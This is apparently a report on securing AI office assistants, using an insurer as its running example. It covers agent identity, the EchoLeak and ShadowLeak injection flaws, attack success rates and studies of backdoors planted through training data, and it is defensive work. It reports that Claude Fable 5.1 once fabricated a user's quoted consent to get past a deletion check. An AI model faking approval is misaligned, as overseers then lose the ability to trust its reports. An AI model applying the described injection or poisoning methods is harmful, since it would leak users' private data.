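The quickest way to set up an agent is to give it an employee's login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that this amounts to giving another person your password. The logs then record the agent's actions as the employee's. If someone plants an instruction in an email and the agent follows it, investigators cannot tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent was responsible. The same problem arises when an agent runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account, a setup that NIST says many developers find convenient.

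A service account shared by many people's agents has a different flaw. Suppose the insurer's 40 claims handlers all use an assistant with one account. The account must be able to open every claim that any of them might need, so a handler can ask the assistant for a claim that the handler has no right to see. The log records only that the assistant opened the claim, so if a customer complains that somebody looked at a medical report, the insurer cannot tell which handler asked for it.

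Delegated authority avoids both problems. The agent has an identity of its own and acts for a named employee within set limits, so each log entry can record who asked and which program did the work. The permissions should be the overlap of three sets:

$$P = E \cap A \cap T$$

Here E is what the employee may do, A is what the agent may ever do, and T is what the current task needs. A claims handler might be allowed to open 3,000 motor claims and approve payments. The insurer might allow the assistant to read claims but never to approve payments. If an email concerns one claim, the assistant should get a token that can only read that claim. When one agent passes work to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first had, and preferably less.

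### NIST's concept paper

In February 2026, NIST published a draft on how to arrange this, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a demonstration at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, where staff would build working examples from commercial products and publish a guide to what they did. The paper sets no requirements.

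The demonstration would cover how systems distinguish agents from people, grant an agent permissions, link it to the employee it acts for, and log what it does. It would also track where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that the software can adjust the agent's permissions accordingly. For example, the insurer's assistant might lose its permission to send mail while handling a message from a stranger.

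Booth and colleagues mostly want to reuse existing standards. OAuth would handle permissions, the SPIFFE framework would give each running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM would create and remove agents' accounts across many systems. This is sensible because companies already have software that supports some of these standards, and a separate system for agents would add another list of accounts that companies might forget to maintain.

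The paper leaves harder questions open, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. An agent with too little access keeps stopping, but granting too much means issuing a broad token again. Issuing a new narrow token for each step would help, but something would still have to decide whether the step is reasonable. The paper also leaves open what to do when an agent combines data from several sources. An employee may be allowed to see a colleague's travel bookings and a list of law firms' invoices, but an agent that puts them together might reveal a secret merger.

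The first project would leave out agents from untrusted sources outside the company. It would therefore help the insurer with its own assistant, but not with a customer's personal agent that logs in to file a claim. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are the harder case, because if a customer shares a password with an agent, the company may be unable to tell the two apart.

The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk in November. The demonstration was still being planned then.

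### How many organisations manage these identities

There does not seem to be a reliable independent figure for 2026. NIST says that giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common, but does not estimate how common.

In August 2026 the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Zscaler's leftover token is a reason to be cautious about any survey that relies on companies' own answers. A company with a good process for retiring old connections could honestly have said that it managed its tokens and still have lost data through one of them. A better survey would ask each company for its list of connected applications and compare it with the tokens that its main services still accept.

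### What the controls cost

Address restrictions protected Okta, but setting them up took significant effort. Okta first had to route its employees' connections through a private network with known addresses. Its security chief told CyberScoop that restricting a connection can take days or weeks of testing and investigation, and the work depends on every supplier involved. A small firm with 50 connected applications might reasonably do this only for the two or three that hold customer data.

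Narrow permissions also cause failures. An administrator can start well by logging which permissions a connection uses for a month and removing the rest, but a program that prepares the annual accounts may then fail in January. Changing credentials frequently causes similar failures whenever a program misses a change. Administrators are then tempted to restore broad access and leave it in place. Recording each exception with an expiry date is safer.

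Emergency revocation can disrupt a whole business. Drift was offline for 11 days. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as a precaution, although there was no evidence of malicious activity on it. While the connection was down, salespeople could not import records from Salesforce or see their deals and forecasts, and Salesloft's staff later had to help customers reconcile the data in the two systems. Cutting the connection was probably right when nobody yet knew how far the attackers had got. A company that has practised working without a connection for a day will find it easier to decide to cut one.

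NIST warns that people who see too many approval requests start approving them without reading, which weakens the most obvious safeguard for agents, asking a person before each risky step. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending someone login requests until the person accepts one. Suppose a claims handler deals with 60 emails a day and the assistant asks for four approvals per email. At ten seconds each, the 240 approvals take 40 minutes a day. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the handler will see a malicious one about every 42 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

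The insurer could instead let the assistant read the claim in question without asking and require approval only for payments and for messages to new addresses. NIST mentions another approach, in which the user approves a plan for the whole task at the start. Either way, the handler might see three requests a day and would have time to read them.

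## When the assistant reads a hostile message: Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025

An approval request protects a company only if the assistant does something that triggers one. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside a company's email, documents and chats. An outsider could send an employee an email whose text made Copilot gather private information and send it out of the company while it answered an ordinary question. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

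### The EchoLeak flaw

Aim's researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. They told Microsoft about it in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public learned of it on 11 June.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, or critical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. It fixed the service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they also could not fix it themselves during the roughly four months between the report and the patch.

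The weakness allowed indirect prompt injection. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the company's files and messages for text relevant to a question and gives the results to the language model along with the question. An email from a stranger can therefore end up in the same prompt as a confidential contract. In this attack, the outsider's text made the model use data that the outsider had no right to see, which Aim's researchers call an "LLM scope violation". According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, that data could come from the user's Outlook email, OneDrive and SharePoint files, or Teams chats.

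The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the researchers got past three defences Copilot already had: a filter for injected instructions, a mechanism that removed links from answers, and a restriction on the web domains that Copilot's page could contact.

People usually call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack, although the victim in Aim's demonstration did ask Copilot about a subject that the hostile email also mentioned. Employees are supposed to ask Copilot questions, so the victim made no mistake that training could have corrected. Even if the training at UC San Diego Health had cut clicks to zero, it would not have helped against this attack. The outcome depended on decisions by Microsoft's engineers and, to a lesser extent, by the administrators who chose what Copilot could search.

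A similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected the theft.

### How old sharing mistakes become a new exposure

Copilot can search whatever its user has permission to open, so a claims handler can't use it to read the board's minutes. However, permissions are often wider than anyone intended, so this limit doesn't guarantee least privilege.

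Suppose that in 2019 someone at the insurer shared a folder of medical reports with the whole company because a colleague needed one file. Nobody ever removed the access. For years the mistake did little harm because hardly anyone knew the folder existed. But when someone asks an assistant about a claimant, its search may bring up that claimant's medical report, even if the person asking has never heard of the folder.

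If twelve people need the folder and 2,000 can open it, an attacker who can hijack any employee's assistant has 2,000 ways to reach it instead of twelve. Before switching the assistant on, the insurer should look for folders that are open to everyone and ask each folder's owner who still needs access. It could also exclude the most sensitive folders from the assistant's search. These steps reduce what an attacker can steal, but they don't protect the files an employee needs or the employee's own mailbox.

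### Training models to resist injected instructions

Laboratories now use adversarial training against prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that only writes injections, which OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when it made a defender fail, and rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, because a model that ignored every document would be safe but useless. GPT-Red's attacks correspond to the inner maximisation in the adversarial-training formula, and the defenders' training corresponds to the outer minimisation.

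GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84% of test scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability.

The difficulty is that a stranger can send an email-reading assistant any text, in any language and at any length. With images, researchers can limit the attacker to changes below a certain size and search those changes fairly thoroughly. Training the assistant covers only the attacks that GPT-Red happens to find.

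PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* suggests how much may lie outside that part. In this test, by a company that sells AI security services, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 33.3% of cases. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI measured direct injections from the attacker it had used in training, while PromptArmor hid attacks based on its own research in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Mądry and colleagues' image networks had a similar problem when trained only against a one-step attack.

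### Filters before and after the model

An input filter checks documents before the model acts on them and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. An output filter checks what the model is about to display or do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, describes both. The company argues that an attacker would have to defeat each one independently. Copilot also had input and output filters, and Aim's researchers defeated each of them.

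Filters have trouble with disguised text because the model may decode a meaning that the filter missed. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) reported an attack of this kind on Grok, xAI's assistant. Grok was still leaking data then, although xAI had known since June. The same week, other researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal a password.

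Tests can also make a filter look safer than it is. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a setting called auto mode, in which software, rather than the user, decides whether to allow an action. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to attack it. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and never succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack that worked about 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

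If 720 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 0.4%. But that estimate applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool, and Rehberger's was not. A buyer who sees a score of zero should ask who designed the attacks and whether the designers could change them after each failure.

### Keeping hostile text away from private data

The programmer Willison (2025) explains EchoLeak with what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send data out. A system with all three can leak private data. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft, even if the attacker completely controls what the model writes.

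Each removal makes the assistant less useful. After EchoLeak, the security specialist Ensar Seker recommended that companies stop tools like Copilot from taking in external email. That would remove the untrusted text, but the insurer bought its assistant to answer those emails. Without access to private data, the assistant could not look up a policy.

The insurer could split the work instead. One model reads the customer's email and has no access to anything else. It fills in a form with a policy number, a date and a type of claim chosen from a list. A second program checks the form, looks up the policy and passes the details to a claims handler. An instruction injected into the email could make the first model enter the wrong policy number, but the instruction itself could not reach the second program because the form has no free-text field.

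The protection weakens if someone adds a box for "other comments" and lets a second model read it, but customers write things that don't fit any list. The split therefore suits routine claims best. For unusual claims, the handler could read the email without the assistant's help.

Blocking outside connections is often the least disruptive of the three measures, because an assistant that drafts replies rarely needs to contact other websites. But it is easy to do badly. Copilot restricted outside connections, and the researchers still found a gap. Engineers have to consider every automatic connection, including those that load pictures or previews, as well as the "send" button.

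Separation also has to cover the software that turns a model's output into actions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents, that let an injection run unauthorised code. Testing the model alone would not have found these flaws.

### What human approval can catch

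Requiring a person to approve payments and emails to new addresses limits the damage from an injection, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak. That attack relied on the assistant searching files and displaying an answer, which are too routine for a company to require approval each time.

The software must also receive the user's approval through a channel that the model cannot write to. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit consent, and the model supplied a made-up quotation of the user giving it. No attacker was involved, and such workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, but an attacker could inject an instruction that makes the model do the same. A button that only the user can press avoids the problem because the software doesn't depend on the model's account of what the user said.

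### How often attacks succeed in 2026

Success rates mean little without the number of attempts, because an attacker can usually send another email. The next table shows results from two public tests, one by PromptArmor and one by the security firm Gray Swan. PromptArmor labels its figures "k=5", the usual notation for five attempts. Gray Swan built its test with the British and US governments' AI testing institutes, and Anthropic reports results from it. The test replays attacks that had worked on several models in public competitions.

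| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | 5 | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | 5 | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | 5 | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | PromptArmor | 5 | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | PromptArmor | 5 | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | PromptArmor | 5 | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | 15 | 1.0% |
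| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan | 15 | 9.2% |

Cross gives a failure rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol of 2.87% on indirect injections, compared with 0.01% on direct ones. The indirect figure comes from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, and Cross does not give the number of attempts behind it.

The choice of model clearly matters, since Grok 4.5 failed nearly forty times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon on the same test. Comparisons across tests are much less reliable, as Opus 5 did worse in five attempts at PromptArmor's test than in fifteen at Gray Swan's. Even results from tests with the same name may not be comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's test as 2.0% after 15 attempts, while Anthropic's September figure is 4.8%, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more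 attacks.

Models have improved quickly. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded within a hundred attempts 99% of the time. The gap between 63% and 99% suggests that some tasks were hard to break even with repeated attempts, while others were easy. A company would want to know which kind its own task is, but the average doesn't show this.

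All of these tests use attacks written in advance. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can create a false sense of security, and also reports results against Gray Swan's Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 programming tasks. An earlier version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 with extended reasoning on and no injection filters. A version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model.

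The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without injection filters and 12.80% with them. Preventing more than three-quarters of the successes is a large benefit if each attempt has a downside for the attacker. But Shade still succeeded at least once on 36 of the 40 tasks, compared with 38 without filters, so the filters would have done little to stop an attacker who could keep trying.

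These figures overstate the danger to an ordinary company. Shade trained on the same 40 tasks that Anthropic used for the test, and a real attacker rarely knows the target that well or can make 200 attempts unnoticed. The weakness also varies with the kind of work. When models operated a computer through its screen, an earlier version of Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 2,800 attempts.

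All of the stronger Shade's successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 test were on requests that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered. Anthropic's software hands some requests that might involve hacking to Opus 4.8, and about 64% of the requests in this test went there. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, which is encouraging, although those requests may have contained easier attacks. The results also mean that a filter against misuse for hacking made these attacks more likely to succeed. Buyers need to ask which models may answer their requests.

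### Better models or tighter limits

The case for relying mainly on better models has become much stronger in a year. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying of Opus 5 that the attack success rate "drops to ~0" when a well-trained model is combined with input filters and auto mode. Anthropic's later browser test supports his claim, since none of the attacks in 110 scenarios worked against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. Tight limits also make assistants less useful. Samsung's experience suggests that some employees will paste a customer's email into a private account if the approved assistant is too restricted to help.

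People who favour structural limits reply that these rates describe past attacks. Opus 5's jump from 2.68% to 90.93% and Rehberger's result are both good evidence for their view. They also attribute the problem to language models having no way to receive commands and data separately, which is how programmers can prevent a similar problem in databases. SuperAlign reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that the problem may never be fully solved for this reason. OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. In March 2026, according to Penligent's summary of its guidance, OpenAI advised developers to design systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited harm.

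Much of the disagreement is about how low an attack's success rate has to be. Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 hostile emails a year and each has an independent 0.1% chance of hijacking the assistant. The chance of at least one success is then 86%. If a better model cut the chance per email to 0.01%, the yearly chance would fall to 18%. Real successes would be less independent, because wording that works on one inbox will probably work on many others.

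If the assistant can search all 600,000 customer records and send them out, one successful attack a year could be ruinous, and even 18% is too high. If it can open only the policy an email concerns, the insurer would expect to lose about two records a year with the weaker model, and might reasonably decide that the better model isn't worth a higher price. Companies should therefore rely mainly on structural limits wherever a single successful attack would do unacceptable damage. Where the worst outcome is a bad draft, a good model with filters is probably enough.

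### What criminals have done so far

The best-documented injection attacks on office assistants are still researchers' demonstrations. Microsoft knew of no victims of EchoLeak, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no evidence of a campaign using ShadowLeak. According to Cross, OpenAI's testers, working in simulated environments, have produced injections that copy themselves into an agent's emails, files and Slack messages.

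Cross also cites an IBM estimate that the average breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million, which would imply a fair number of real cases. However, the one large theft the article describes involved no AI agent. In January 2026, thieves took $40 million from the cryptocurrency company Step Finance by compromising executives' devices. Criminals who can still get in that way have less reason to learn a new method.

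A lack of known victims is weaker evidence here than for most attacks that nobody was affected, because the victim doesn't have to click on anything and may not notice the attack, and the data can leave from the supplier's servers. To find out whether it had been attacked, the insurer would need someone to check the document logs that OWASP recommends.

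## Monitoring training data: the 250-document poisoning experiment

An investigator can use document logs to see what the insurer's assistant read before it gave an answer, but not what its model was trained on, which may include millions of web pages that nobody at the insurer has seen. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to poison a model of every size they tried. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

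### How the experiment worked

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Tokens here are words or parts of words, not access tokens like those stolen from Drift.

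The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers planted a harmless backdoor meant to make the model write gibberish after a chosen phrase and normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained the phrase followed by random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it in a freshly trained model, whereas many harmful behaviours show up reliably only after further training.

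To measure success, they gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here m is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. A perplexity of 50 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

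The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's charts show a rise of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others, so the extra clean text did not protect the larger models. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

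The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

The figure of 250 is a rough guide. The researchers tried nothing between 100 and 250, and a different behaviour could need more or fewer documents. Anthropic also points out that an attacker who could get one page into the training data could make that page longer. In its view, attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get their text in at all.

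### From gibberish to harmful behaviour

A model that produces gibberish after a strange phrase is a nuisance. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and their largest model was small compared with today's best. Two studies from 2026 provide some of the missing evidence.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters of a well-known open dataset. The product of these three rates is 0.13%, so an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents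 into the training set. A program could do this, but it would be hard to hide from the companies that run comment systems. Of the pages with comments, 85% used WordPress, so better spam controls there would help a lot.

The researchers then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the training text, the highest dose tested, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training, the difference fell to 2.6 points, though the smallest model kept more of the bias.

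Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a command the attacker chose, then did all the later training on clean data. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 13% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion.

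So later training weakened the planted opinion most in the larger models, while the planted command persisted best in those models. A likely reason is that instruction training constantly affects a model's general opinions but does not correct its response to a trigger that never appears in that training. The two groups also measured different things, so I would not read much into the exact figures.

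Neither result shows that 250 documents can plant a dangerous behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 0.1% of the training text was about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full 0.1%. Because all the models were trained on the same amount of text, we can't tell whether the attack requires a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage of the text. An attacker would probably need far more than 250 documents to plant a dangerous behaviour, but a 1.4% success rate is still too high for an agent that can delete files.

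### What a random sample can find

An obvious check is to have people read some of the data. Suppose a collection holds N documents, K of them poisoned, and reviewers read n documents chosen at random. Each poisoned document escapes the sample with a probability of 1 − n/N, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is very nearly

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)^{K}$$

With 250 poisoned documents among 10 million, the chances are as follows.

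| Documents read | At least one found, if reviewers recognise all of them | At least one found, if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22% | 12% |
| 50,000 | 71% | 47% |
| 120,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 240,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

Reading 120,000 documents at one minute each would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. On average, that sample would contain only three of the 250 poisoned documents. The developer would know about the attack but would still have to find the other 247.

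The formula depends on the share of documents that reviewers read, so the method also works well for small collections. If the insurer fine-tunes its model on 50,000 emails and 250 are poisoned, reading about 600 of the emails gives a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned email. A claims handler could do that in two days. The weak point is that reviewers may not recognize a poisoned email when they read it, because a plausible message about a burst pipe doesn't stand out the way a page of random tokens does.

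### Approved sources

Most of the checks an organisation needs are in guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published in May with the US National Security Agency, the FBI, CISA and the British and New Zealand cyber security centres. It covers data from planning and collection through to daily operation. The poisoning experiment, which came out five months later, undermines one piece of its advice. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them, but Souly and colleagues' models trained on 20 times more clean text and still had their backdoors. Clean training after the poisoned documents did weaken one of the backdoors, but slowly.

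The agencies first advise organisations to use data from authoritative sources where possible and to record where each item came from. They say an organisation that can't check web-crawled data properly should not use it. For the insurer, this could mean using a short list of websites run by regulators and insurers instead of a general search for pages about insurance.

Strangers can add text to a source after it has been approved. A regulator's website might have a public comment section, and anyone can write to the insurer's own mailbox. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from pages before training, or giving less weight to pages where people can post without an account.

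For a downloaded model, the agencies recommend asking the supplier to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. The certificate is useful, but a supplier that never looked for compromised data could sign it honestly, so the insurer should also ask which checks the supplier ran and what it found.

### Hashes at collection

A cryptographic hash serves as a file's fingerprint and changes if the file does. If whoever compiles a dataset publishes a hash for every item, people who download it later can discard any item that has changed.

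In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed why training data needs monitoring. They studied ten datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, and calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large ones. They bought a few domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

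Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the recommended integrity checks. Publishing hashes only helps if download tools check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but nearly all third-party download tools ignored them.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes. When Carlini and colleagues re-downloaded a dataset of 408 million images nine months after its release, about 183 million had changed noticeably. They examined some of the affected domains and found nothing malicious, yet a strict hash check would have discarded about 45% of the dataset. I think strict checking is still the right choice for a company that can do without the lost data, but the loss explains why people who compile datasets have been reluctant to adopt it.

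A hash cannot detect data that was already bad when the hash was computed. Wikipedia, for example, publishes copies of its articles twice a month, and Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict when the copying program will reach a given article. A false edit made just before then stays in the published copy even if a volunteer removes it from the website minutes later, and the copy's hash will still match. The agencies suggest copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits until someone has reviewed them. General web crawls have no trusted original to hash, so the agencies suggest trusting an item, such as an image and its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. This makes poisoning harder, but it also discards true information that only one site has published.

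### Signed records of each change

After training data is collected, engineers remove duplicates, strip out names and correct labels. The agencies want the original version to carry a digital signature, which proves who approved it and that nobody has altered it since. They want anyone who later changes the data to sign the new version. The records go into a database that people can add to but not edit. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the run stops and the organisation audits the whole database.

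At the insurer, an engineer who replaces customers' names with invented ones would save the result as a new version and keep the old one. If an investigator later finds an odd sentence in 300 emails, they can compare the two versions to see whether the sentence was in the emails when they arrived or was added with the engineer's change.

A poisoned version can still carry a valid signature, because a dishonest engineer or a thief who has stolen the engineer's signing key can sign it. The record then helps investigators identify the account that was used, but it doesn't prevent the poisoning. Keeping everything forever may also conflict with a duty to delete personal data, and the agencies accept that some old material must be deleted. The insurer could delete an email's text and keep its hash and history.

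### Filters and outlier detection

Filters look for documents that differ from the rest, for example in their vocabulary or in a model's numerical representation of them. The agencies recommend running these filters before every training or fine-tuning run.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removes crude poisoning, such as planted gibberish, but that about two-thirds of planted false claims came through with their meaning intact.

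Defences have performed poorly against subtler poisoning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge on fine-tuning data from many contributors. The detectors were set to flag 2% of examples, about the true share of poisoned ones, and most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned fine-tuning data that survived 11 defences, although most of their datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), also concludes that most defences applied during training do little against poisoned examples that look normal.

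The attack in the 250-document experiment failed with 100 documents, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have defeated it. An attacker who expected such a filter could plant 2,500 documents instead, and the filter would then have to remove 96% of them. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly everything.

Developers with plenty of data can at least filter it strictly. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of 10 million harmless documents, they can delete those 100,000 without anyone reading them. The same error rate would remove 500 of the insurer's 50,000 emails, probably including the most unusual claims, which its assistant most needs to learn from. The insurer should therefore have someone read the flagged emails rather than delete them automatically.

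### Write access limited by role

Least privilege applies to training data too. The insurer's claims handlers need to add emails to the collection but not edit old ones. Its engineers need to propose changes, which a colleague can approve. The training program needs only read access to the collection.

NIST's outline for predictive AI lists some related candidate controls but doesn't yet give details. One restricts who may make changes, and another calls for an automatic response when an integrity check fails, which would fit the agencies' rule about stopping the training run.

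Limits on write access do not stop people who are supposed to contribute from submitting poisoned data. A claimant who sends a poisoned email is using the mailbox as intended, and the handler who files it has done nothing wrong.

### Tests for planted behaviour

Developers normally test a new model on examples kept out of its training data. These tests measure ordinary performance, which a backdoor does not affect. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. The poisoned models almost never produced the harmful command without the trigger.

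The same problem affects a rule of thumb in the agencies' guidance, because a backdoor doesn't change a model's performance until someone uses it. The agencies say that a slow change in performance suggests that the world has drifted away from the training data, while an abrupt one suggests an attack. That rule may work for poisoning that damages the whole model.

A tester therefore has to search for a trigger without knowing what it is. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does this using three signs. First, poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and certain prompts make them output fragments of those examples. Second, their attention to the trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. The scanner gets the model to output memorised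 text, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly the model shows the three signs.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The scanner needs the model's weights, so the insurer could run it on a downloaded model but not on one it rents through the internet. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly unsafe code in many different ways is harder to find.

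Other methods may give only a hint of a model's hidden trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases related to one model's trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour, so an investigator would have to guess the actual trigger.

A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean. Since neither the data nor the model can be fully checked, Hu and colleagues regard limits on what an agent may do as the more practical defence. Letting an assistant open only one policy at a time limits the damage a backdoor can do, much as it limits the damage from a hostile email.

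### Rolling back and retraining

If a check finds a problem, the insurer needs an earlier version of the model to put back into service and an earlier version of the data to train a new one. It also needs the training settings and the downloaded base model, because the data alone won't reproduce the old result.

This might take the insurer a day or two, but Graf and colleagues warn that the developer of a large model may have to retrain it from scratch. Some repairs take less work. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites research in which a specialised form of adversarial training made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger. It worked on the models tested, but there is no guarantee that it will work on others.

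Rollback doesn't detect poisoning, and it helps only if the older version is clean. Suppose the insurer discovers in June that a claimant has been sending poisoned emails since January of the previous year. Restoring last month's model wouldn't help, because it was also trained on those emails. The signed records show which versions contain them, but if the insurer has kept only the last three versions, it has no clean one to restore.

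### Data that arrives after training

Much of what shapes an assistant is added after the original developer has finished with it. The agencies want organisations to retest a model each time they add new data or user feedback, and to protect these additions as carefully as the original training data.

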